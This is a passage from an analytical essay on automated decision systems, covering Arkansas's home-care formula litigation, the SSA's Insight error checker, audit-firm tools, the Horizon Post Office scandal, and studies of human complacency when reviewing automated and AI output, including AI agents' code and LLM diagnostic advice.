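Appeals hadn't exposed the faults either. De Liban told Lecher that only nine of 196 people who appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds. A state legislator later cited nine successes in 281 appeals over two years, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer for Disability Rights Arkansas, explained that people could win only by showing that the state's notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. The success rate of about 3% was therefore not evidence that the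 formula was nearly always right. Nichols said a person had lost even after doctors and nurses testified that the person would probably die without more hours. A member with cerebral palsy whose answers were all correct couldn't win by pointing out the mistake in the code, and didn't know about it anyway.

Even a successful appeal would have helped only one person. Tech Policy Press points out that winning doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal over the same problem. When Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in internal emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. Another official wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

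### What the courts decided

The courts ruled for the plaintiffs several times, but those rulings concerned how the state had explained and adopted the formula, not how many hours people needed. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* shows that in an early order in 2016, the federal court protected Jacobs's hours but declined to stop the state from using its assessment tool. On 1 November 2016, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the state had given inadequate notice. According to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), an Eighth Circuit appeals court opinion in a later case, Marshall ordered that notices explain the reduction in plain terms and refer specifically to the method and the person's health.

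Calo and Citron describe the ruling as a ban on automated home-care decisions until the state could explain them. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), the ruling applied only to Jacobs, and the state promised to fix its notices for everyone else. The state then changed its notices and kept using the formula, which fits the narrower account.

Seven members then sued in state court, arguing that Arkansas hadn't properly told the public what it was adopting. They won a temporary order in February 2017, which the state's supreme court upheld. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it completed the proper rulemaking process. Within days, the department tried to bring the formula back with an emergency rule. Griffen blocked the rule and held the department in contempt, though the state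 supreme court overturned the contempt order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department hadn't shown it had asked the federal agency about other methods before adopting the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Stopping the formula also did harm. The state said it had no other approved way to set hours. By the end of August 2018, it had not assigned hours to 1,869 new members, and 2,411 members were overdue for reassessment. Mark White, a deputy director at the department, said several people had gone into institutions while they waited. In September, two legislative committees recommended against approving the formula.

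In January 2019, Arkansas moved to another tool, again with nurses who ask questions and an algorithm that sorts people into tiers. De Liban said the new tool removed about 30% of previously eligible members from the program, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). Three members sued after the state cut off or reduced their care while their appeals were pending. The state conceded that it had done so by mistake and agreed to pay $460,000 to settle the case, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

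### Did the formula serve a budget?

Many critics believe that formulas like this one are mainly a way to ration money. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a report on the algorithms that states use to decide who qualifies for home care, calls such tools political and budgetary. It points out that a person can qualify in one state and not in another, which would be odd if the tools measured need objectively. The report covers eligibility tools in five other places, so its argument applies to Arkansas only by analogy.

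The Arkansas formula left the most important budget decision to the state. It could show that one group needed twice as much care as another, but 20 and 40 hours fit that ratio as well as 15 and 30. Arkansas chose the hours, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based them on. Officials could therefore say truthfully that the formula treated people in the same group alike, but not that objectivity required giving Dobbs 32 hours.

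There is less direct evidence that Arkansas wanted to save money. Calo and Citron write that the agency hoped to do so and cite Lecher, but Lecher's article describes cost pressure on states in general and quotes Arkansas officials only on objectivity. De Liban found during the litigation that the state had made no projections of the size of the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). An agency set on saving a particular sum would normally estimate it first.

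Cutting hours could also be a poor way to save. The state estimated that an ARChoices member cost an average of $18,170 a year, including $8,504 for the program's own services, while a person in an institution cost $50,100. Cutting the average member's services by a quarter would save about $2,130. Moving one member into an institution would add about $31,930, canceling the savings from 15 such cuts. De Liban knew of two people who had gone into institutions because of reduced care.

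Fairness is also a reason to care about the budget. When Arkansas created ARChoices, it eliminated a waiting list of 554 people. A nurse setting one person's hours doesn't see the people who get nothing because the money has run out. If some people receive 56 hours and others with the same needs receive none, equal treatment may require taking hours from the first group. State Representative Kim Hammer asked in 2018 whether the formula was "unfairly punishing" members so that the program could serve more people, and how it had affected spending. It is hard to see how anyone could have answered without data on the size of the cuts. The state also merged two programs at the same time, so the formula may not have been what ended the waiting list.

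### Which premise failed

The first premise holds, but it supports the state's case less than officials implied. They reasonably wanted people with equal needs to be treated equally, but the formula based treatment on scores, and the case of the person with quadriplegia and dementia shows how poorly a score can reflect someone's needs.

The second premise was plausible but untested. Nurses with wide leeway probably did give similar people different hours, since nearly every profession researchers have studied shows this kind of noise. But members pointed out that the state had offered no evidence of bias, and a noise audit would have been a cheap way to check for inconsistency. De Liban told legislators that Legal Aid had received no complaints about hours before 2016. That is weak evidence that the nurses were consistent, because people with too few hours rarely know how many a similar stranger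 receives.

As with the Australian tool, the answers could still add some noise. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. De Liban said that the same people got wildly different scores from one assessment to the next even though their condition hadn't changed, while Fries said studies suggest that this rarely happens. If De Liban is right, a member's hours still depended on the nurse, but neither the member nor the nurse could see how.

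The third premise failed most clearly. Hoffman's team knew how long workers stayed, and Angelova's had evidence about how defendants behaved, so both could compare outcomes and say that overrides made decisions worse. Arkansas had no such evidence that its version of the formula gave people the right hours, and for hundreds of people the software wasn't running the formula correctly. Research showing that overrides make good scores worse doesn't justify forbidding people to correct scores that nobody has checked.

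Idaho made a similar mistake with a home-care budget tool that it built itself. According to Calo and Citron, a federal court found that the state had known up to 15% of recipients wouldn't receive enough money but had never checked how many actually didn't. The court urged regular testing and a robust appeals process. Richard Eppink, a civil-liberties lawyer, told Lecher that Idaho's existing appeals were of little use because the officials who heard them felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

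### Would the nurses have caught the errors?

Fries believed in the formula and thought the old system irrational, but had still advised Arkansas to let people keep their old hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give humans some room to change the results. The state didn't follow the advice, and Fries told Lecher that what it did was "really stupid". The advice fits the algebra above, in which even an unreliable nurse improves the average award if the agency limits the size of the correction.

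Nurses with that power would probably have protected some people. Jacobs was bedridden and fed through a tube, so a nurse who saw her had good reason to doubt that she suddenly needed 11 fewer hours a week. The example of the Allegheny screeners suggests that staff who know a case can sense that a number is wrong without knowing why. But De Liban recalls the Arkansas nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer".

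Any one nurse is less likely to have discovered the cause. Nearly half of all members were losing hours, so a nurse who objected to every surprising cut would have objected constantly. Most of those cuts came from the formula's design and the state's choice of hours. The missing diabetes items would have been especially hard to spot if their effect was as small as Fries thought.

The cerebral palsy mistake would have been easier to find if somebody had collected the nurses' objections. Suppose 100 nurses each handle four members with cerebral palsy, and they normally object to 10% of awards but to 40% of the miscoded ones. A typical nurse then objects to one or two of the four awards, where less than one would be normal, and sees nothing unusual. The department would see 160 objections where it expected 40, all with the same diagnosis. De Liban found problems in much the same way, by comparing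 many people's cases.

If nurses had been able to override the formula, those used to awarding 56 hours might have restored the old hours wherever they could, even where the formula was right, and members with a sympathetic nurse would have received more hours than others. But the department could have learned from nurses without letting them change awards. It could have asked each nurse to write down the hours they would have given before seeing the formula's result, and looked for diagnoses where the two figures repeatedly differed.

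## Auditability: what a complete record does and does not show

Arkansas recorded its nurses' answers and the hours its software awarded, but the state didn't catch the cerebral palsy mistake itself. The records were good evidence that a nurse had asked the questions and that the software had processed the answers, but they were no evidence that the hours were right.

Suppose a cook checks a restaurant's refrigerator every morning, writes down the temperature and initials the page. The log can show that somebody took a reading each day and, if it names the thermometer and the shelf, that the cook took every reading in the same way. But it can't show that the food was cold enough, because the thermometer may be wrong. If the thermometer reads 3°C too low, a refrigerator that was at 7°C all year will have a log with 365 entries of 4°C.

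A digital sensor could record the temperature every minute, with no effort from the cook and no missed days. It would take 525,600 readings a year, but if it has the same fault as the thermometer, they will all be 3°C too low. To find the fault, somebody has to put a second thermometer in the refrigerator, one that the manufacturer didn't adjust to match the first.

Automation makes it simple to document that a step happened and that it happened the same way each time. Checking whether the result was right still requires an independent reference, which may be as hard to obtain as before. An organization that automates to improve its decisions can easily end up with excellent evidence that it followed its procedures but very little evidence that its decisions were good.

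### Insight, a checker for disability decisions

The U.S. Social Security Administration has good reason to want consistency. People who are denied disability benefits can ask for a hearing before one of its administrative law judges. For many years some judges granted benefits in 10% of their cases and others in 90%, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). Claimants who lose at the hearing can go to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

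*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, a program that staff at the agency's appeals office built to flag possible errors in written decisions. The program extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, looks up data about the claimant in the agency's case system, and uses fixed rules and machine learning to check for about 30 kinds of problem. Agency policy requires judges to answer up to five questions in a set order, which makes a missing step easy to spot.

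Some of these checks use facts from outside the decision. For example, if a judge cites a regulation that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight can compare it with the claimant's date of birth. But it mainly checks for contradictions within the decision and departures from policy. A decision could pass every such check and still be wrong about whether the claimant's back pain rules out a desk job.

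The Social Security Administration (2024) says Insight is meant to improve the "quality, speed, and consistency" of decisions. Speed mattered because the number of people waiting for a hearing had grown from about 705,000 in 2010 to 1.12 million in 2016. Still, the agency kept people in the process. Insight doesn't propose an outcome, and staff see on-screen reminders that a flag is only a starting point for their own analysis. Insight is therefore evidence against the claim that systems adopted for consistency get less human review, at least of individual cases. The agency did, however, neglect to keep measuring whether the program worked.

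### The early study

The appeals office did measure it at first. Its analysts review judges' decisions and make recommendations to more senior adjudicators, who can return a case if the analyst's work isn't good enough. In 2017 the office let all its analysts use Insight if they wished, then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. Adjudicators returned 12.6% of the cases in which analysts had used Insight and 21.5% of the others, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). Insight users also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average.

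These figures don't show how much of the difference Insight caused, because analysts chose when to use it. Suppose Insight has no effect, and adjudicators return 8% of careful analysts' cases and 25% of hurried analysts' cases. The careful analysts like new tools and use Insight for 80% of their cases, while the hurried ones use it for 30%. If each group handles 1,000 cases, the results are as follows.

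| Analysts | Used Insight | Cases | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 800 | 64 (8%) |
| Careful | No | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Hurried | Yes | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| Hurried | No | 700 | 175 (25%) |
| All | Yes | 1,100 | 139 (12.6%) |
| All | No | 900 | 191 (21.2%) |

A useless program would then produce almost exactly the gap the appeals office found. The real analysts probably didn't divide so neatly, and Insight may well have helped. The office could have tested whether it did by making the program available for a random half of the cases.

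The adjudicators weren't a fully independent reference either, because they used Insight themselves about 25% of the time. An adjudicator who sees the same flags as the analyst is more likely to be satisfied with the analyst's work.

Analysts with Insight also recorded more errors in the judges' decisions, 0.9 per case against 0.7 without it. That could mean they caught more real errors, or that they accepted some false alarms. A second study checked two of the program's flags and found them correct more than 86% of the time, which makes false alarms a less likely explanation, at least for those two. That figure doesn't measure how many errors Insight missed. One user told the inspector general's office about a decision with several legal errors that Insight hadn't flagged.

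### What the agency stopped measuring

The appeals office stopped updating its performance reports after those five months because staff had to compile them by hand. The SSA Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2019 that, apart from the two studies and some usage statistics, the agency was not regularly tracking whether Insight met its goals.

The hearing offices, where staff use Insight to check drafts before a judge issues them, knew even less. They introduced the program at five sites in September 2017 and finished extending it to the rest a year later. They could have compared the early sites with the others to see whether the Appeals Council sent back fewer of the early sites' decisions, which was the improvement the agency had promised. Instead they counted flags and uses. Employees ran Insight 6,636 times between April and August 2018, with three runs on one draft counted as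 three uses. In February 2019 the agency told the inspector general's office that Insight couldn't guarantee fewer returned cases, because many other factors affect them. Those factors do matter, which is a reason to compare similar offices with and without the program.

The hearing offices required Insight for decisions fully in the claimant's favor, although they had no evidence that it improved those decisions. The appeals office had some evidence of a benefit but left the program optional. The agency's disability policy office had not checked whether the flags matched its policies.

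The agency had other ways to measure quality. Since 2011 it had reviewed a random sample of favorable decisions before paying the claimants, covering 1.6% of them in 2014 and 2015. Such a sample could be a good test of Insight if the reviewers didn't use Insight themselves. Suppose 100 draft decisions contain 40 errors, and the writers use Insight to find and correct the 20 it can detect. Reviewers who rely on Insight would have found 20 errors in the original drafts but find none in the corrected ones, so the decisions look perfect even though 20 errors remain.

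The agency agreed in 2019 to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals, and it has probably done so. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists the inspector general's recommendations that have stayed open for more than a year, and none are about Insight. The inspector general's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026) lists recommendations that the agency accepted and closed but, in the inspector general's view, never carried out, and it includes none from the Insight audit.

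But a closed recommendation only records that somebody completed a step. Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and returned cases had been "limited", and no known public evaluation has filled the gap since. The hearing offices and the Appeals Council were still using Insight in April 2025, when the National Academy of Social Insurance called for continuing evaluation of the agency's AI. That month the SSA Office of the Inspector General published an audit of a different project, a Johns Hopkins University analysis of the disability process, and again asked for measures of whether the work was improving efficiency and accuracy.

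### Automated tools at the largest audit firms

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain serious misstatements. Software can help by checking every ledger entry and flagging unusual ones, where a person would have time for only a sample.

In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and maintain such tools. It inspected their policies, met each firm and looked at a small sample of tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that all six had a process for testing a tool before audit teams could use it, although some processes were less mature and lacked a written policy. The tests included checking for wrong results by comparing a tool's output with the output the firm expected.

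After launch, the firms tracked usage for only some of the more popular tools, typically to find out how many licenses they needed. One firm also compared usage with targets. None formally measured whether the tools improved audits, and meeting a usage target shows only that staff opened the tool.

Most firms tested a tool again only when somebody changed it. That makes sense if the main danger is a faulty update, but it offers little protection against a tool that was wrong from the start, or one that stays the same while accounting practice changes. The FRC praised one firm for requiring a new test at least every three years. Two firms had the person responsible for each tool confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. This confirmation is useful, but someone could truthfully report no change even if the tool had a fault that nobody had noticed.

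Even a tool that checks the whole ledger can't flag a debt that the company never entered. The firms expected audit teams to check that the data going into a tool were complete and accurate, but this requirement wasn't explicit in some of their approval forms for widely used tools.

None of this shows that the tools were bad. Audit quality is hard to measure, since a missed misstatement may surface years later or never. The firms gave their answers in mid-2024, when they were already looking for ways to measure the tools' effect. They also sometimes considered a tool's role when investigating the causes of a particular problem.

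In July 2026, the FRC (2026) published an annual review that combines an assessment of firms' quality systems with inspections of individual audits, though it didn't address this question directly. Audit quality was improving but uneven, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven*. The tools may have contributed to the improvement, but the overall trend doesn't isolate their effect from everything else the firms did. Inspection results are a promising reference point because the inspectors don't work for the firms. A firm could compare its results on audits that used a tool with those on audits that didn't, but if its best teams also used the tool most, the comparison would have the same problem as the Insight study.

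In November the FRC issued guidance on how auditors can stay independent when they use AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). It also warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do to sell clients more services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). The warning is about conflicts of interest, but a firm that had measured the effect of its tools would find it easier to avoid exaggerating.

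These two cases are weak evidence that organizations neglect measurement because they bought a system for quality and assume they got it. The FRC describes better audits as the purpose of the tools, but it didn't investigate why the firms bought them, and saving labor must have been attractive. Organizations can also be careless about measuring savings. The SSA Office of the Inspector General complained that the agency couldn't tell whether its projects to replace old computer systems were meeting their cost goals. Perhaps organizations tend to stop measuring once a system is running, whatever they wanted from it.

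### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the UK's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, and misplaced trust in its records sent innocent people to prison. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon said it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

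The public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams heard that Horizon began in the 1990s as a joint project between the Post Office and the government's benefits department. The department wanted to reduce fraud by replacing paper benefit books with a swipe card, and the Post Office wanted to computerize its counters and accounts. The government abandoned the card in 1999, and the Post Office kept the rest of the system. Horizon is not a clear example of a system adopted for consistency, because less fraud means lower spending and the Post Office also had a business to protect. The case matters more for what people did with the system's records.

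A detailed record can mislead. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, making the branch appear £24,000 short. The entries showed what Horizon had registered, but only a comparison with the cash delivered could show that the missing £24,000 had never existed.

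The law in England and Wales made such records hard to challenge. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping the requirement. It thought the rule was impractical and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

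In principle this placed only a light burden on the defendant. A subpostmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the system was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, held most of the evidence of faults. A defendant needed those records to cast doubt on the system, but it was hard to insist on seeing them without already having some reason for doubt.

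The presumption also encourages people to mistake a system's overall reliability for overwhelming evidence against anyone it implicates. Suppose there are 10,000 branches. In a year, the software creates a false shortfall in 20 of them, and somebody steals from another 20. Horizon's accounts are right in 99.8% of branches, but in half of the 40 branches with a shortfall, nobody took anything. Overall reliability is a poor guide to cases that come to court because the system's figures don't match the cash.

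In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled for a group of subpostmasters, finding that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls and that the original version was far from robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

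The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it. The consultation closed that April. Restoring the old rule in full would revive the objection that prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone and breathalyzer, so the ministry asked about exempting routine evidence such as text messages. Another possibility is to keep the presumption but apply it only when the system's owner has handed over its records of known faults. That would have helped subpostmasters, though perhaps less than it seems, because the Post Office already had a duty to disclose such material and failed to do so.

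### When a log helps and when it replaces review

Without records, nobody could have proved most of this. Fujitsu's engineers had kept logs of known errors and of the problems that branches reported, and these were central to the subpostmasters' case. De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer in Arkansas, also relied on records to work out the home-care formula. If Fujitsu or Arkansas had kept fewer records, the people they harmed would have been worse off.

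Fujitsu's fault logs exposed Horizon, but the Post Office had shown the courts the branch accounts, which listed what Horizon had registered. The fault logs existed because somebody had compared Horizon's output with something else, such as the cash in a till, and noticed that they didn't match. The branch accounts could never have replaced those logs, which depended on human review.

Before the Social Security Administration had Insight, its appeals office recorded why the Appeals Council and federal courts sent decisions back, and charted how often each reason came up in different places. According to Glaze and colleagues, the office found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually worked. It used the results to retrain staff and rewrite unclear guidance. These records were useful because they captured disagreement, including from judges outside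 the agency. Insight could support more work of this kind because, as the catalog entry *INSIGHT* notes, it turns the text of decisions into data that the agency previously didn't have.

A log is most useful to reviewers when it preserves what they need to question a result: the original inputs, the software version, any later changes, and any objections. People with a reason to object must also have access to the log. A subpostmaster who knew that no money was missing had a stronger motive to find the fault than anyone at the Post Office, but had far less access to the evidence.

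A log starts to replace review when people check that a decision's record is complete instead of checking whether the decision was right. This can happen without bad intent, because a missing signature is quicker to find and harder to dispute than a wrong judgment. Suppose a manager has one hour a week to oversee 300 decisions. The manager could confirm that every file is complete, or decide two or three cases again without looking at the original results. The first check often found gaps when clerks filled in the files by hand. Once software fills them in, that check will almost never find any, so the hour is better spent deciding the two or three cases again.

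## Whether people check a reliable system less

A manager who redoes two or three of the system's decisions every week and never finds a mistake will eventually be tempted to spend that hour on something else. That would be complacent unless the system is as reliable as it seems, and organizations seldom know whether it is. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers control how often the system fails.

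### Steady automation in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the system missed. For some people, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others its share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one.

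*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on 24 people, gives more detail. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The steady system caught either 14 or nine in every block, leaving two or seven for the person. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the failure looked like normal operation, as the missing call did at Wimbledon. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the rate for people with the steady system stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but didn't catch up with the alternating group.

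Detection did not differ significantly whether the steady system missed two malfunctions per block or seven. This suggests that steadiness itself lowered detection. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. People therefore have no reason to reassess a steady system, even if its performance is mediocre. But the experiment divided only 24 people among four patterns of reliability, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the number of malfunctions the system missed.

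The simulator's system failed at a steady rate but at unpredictable moments, whereas a consistent system fails on the same kinds of cases. People probably get used to both in much the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether the system was steady or not. An organization might therefore avoid much of the problem by giving review to people whose only task it is. Few reviewers work that way, though, and Australia's home-care assessors certainly have other work to do.

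Later experiments used decision aids, which diagnose a problem and recommend what to do. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that in earlier studies with a simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them had not checked every reading that would have exposed the mistake. In the paper's own experiments, some people looked at the contradictory readings but discounted them or failed to take them in. A failure also changed people's trust and checking more than a run of good performance did.

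### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so the right answers were known. At random, recruiters got no AI, a perfect one, or one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, of which the last 32 counted. These are the results without the perfect AI:

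| Recruiter's help | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| AI that was 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| AI that was 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with none, although the paper's title suggests that good AI makes people careless. The worse AI had a larger effect, making recruiters slow down by half.

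The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were, but the difference was only borderline significant (*p* ≈ 0.05). Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the better AI.

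### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Some of the best recent evidence concerns programmers who review code written by AI agents. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it becomes part of the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 400 reviewers did at least ten of these reviews.

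Reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the earlier half of their records and 36.8% in the later half. With reviews divided into tenths by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller increase is the safer figure because people who did the most reviews may count for more in the later tenths. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

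In the same repositories, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. An easier workload doesn't explain the change either, because the agents' proposals didn't get shorter.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely and kept commenting. This argument isn't convincing, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and the data include no direct measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more errors.

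In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work, which let them count the ones programmers missed. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with the agent. Its code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed an automatic test on two, and passed the test but had a hidden defect on two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

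Most of them had checked the code in some way:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total wouldn't be zero. Measuring how many people check, or how long they spend, can therefore overstate how much review a system gets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct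 because it passed its tests.

The agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks, so a long run of success can't have made these participants complacent. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Vigilance may fade very quickly after a success, but the second figure comes from only six people.

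After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice probably explains some of the improvement.

### Rare errors and slow decline

Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone who is looking for them. People who search X-rays or luggage for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it than people who find it often. One reason is that the same warning sign means less when errors are rare. For example, imagine that 80% of a system's wrong answers look odd to a reviewer, but so do 10% of its right ones. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that an odd-looking answer is wrong is

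(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the chance falls to

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7.5%

A reviewer who investigates odd-looking answers from the better system will find no error about 12 times out of 13. The reviewer may understandably stop investigating them, but will then miss the errors that did look odd. This habit does more harm if the system gets worse and the reviewer keeps ignoring odd-looking answers.

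Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far a system's reliability has to decline before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. They learned its reliability, either 75% or 90%, over about 60 practice trials. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower, with no announcement, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. Each person did this in 12 scenarios.

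After 100 trials, an aid that started at 90% had to lose 4.6 points before half the participants would report a decline. An aid that started at 75% had to lose only 2.5. It might seem that people are simply worse at noticing when a good system declines, but the fitted curves give a more complicated picture. They imply these chances that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials:

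| Actual decline | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid reported declines sooner, partly because they were quicker to report declines that hadn't happened. People with the better aid raised fewer false alarms and were just as good at noticing a large decline. They were worse at noticing the small one, although it should have been easier for them to see. A drop from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, from 10 in 100 to 15, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth.

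Small declines are probably harder to notice in everyday work than in the study. The participants knew that the aid might get worse, and they inspected each screen themselves. Someone who oversees a benefits formula may have no reason to expect a decline and no easy way to see which awards are wrong.

### When professionals get wrong advice

Medical trials show how often trained people catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic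 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The AI's advice was wrong in only half of the cases. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the rest, the group given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases where it appeared. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap could come from lacking correct advice rather than following wrong advice.

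*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a larger study that did have a baseline. In it, 223 health professionals did a simulated diagnosis task, and wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, reading the model's reasoning didn't protect doctors from its misleading answers either, though the estimates were extremely imprecise.

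*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a chance to build trust in the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
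|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with bad advice. The study doesn't show how much the ten good suggestions contributed to these errors, because every group received them.

None of these medical studies tests whether people check a more reliable system less. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in the altered set were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 30% of the later ones were, which is far too many for a reliable system. The studies do show that people who see an output before it takes effect often let errors through. That makes each check less valuable, which matters when deciding whether to check at all.

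### When checking less is rational

The main objection to talk of complacency is that people should check a reliable system less. The thrifty city with the heating grants was following a general rule, that a check pays when

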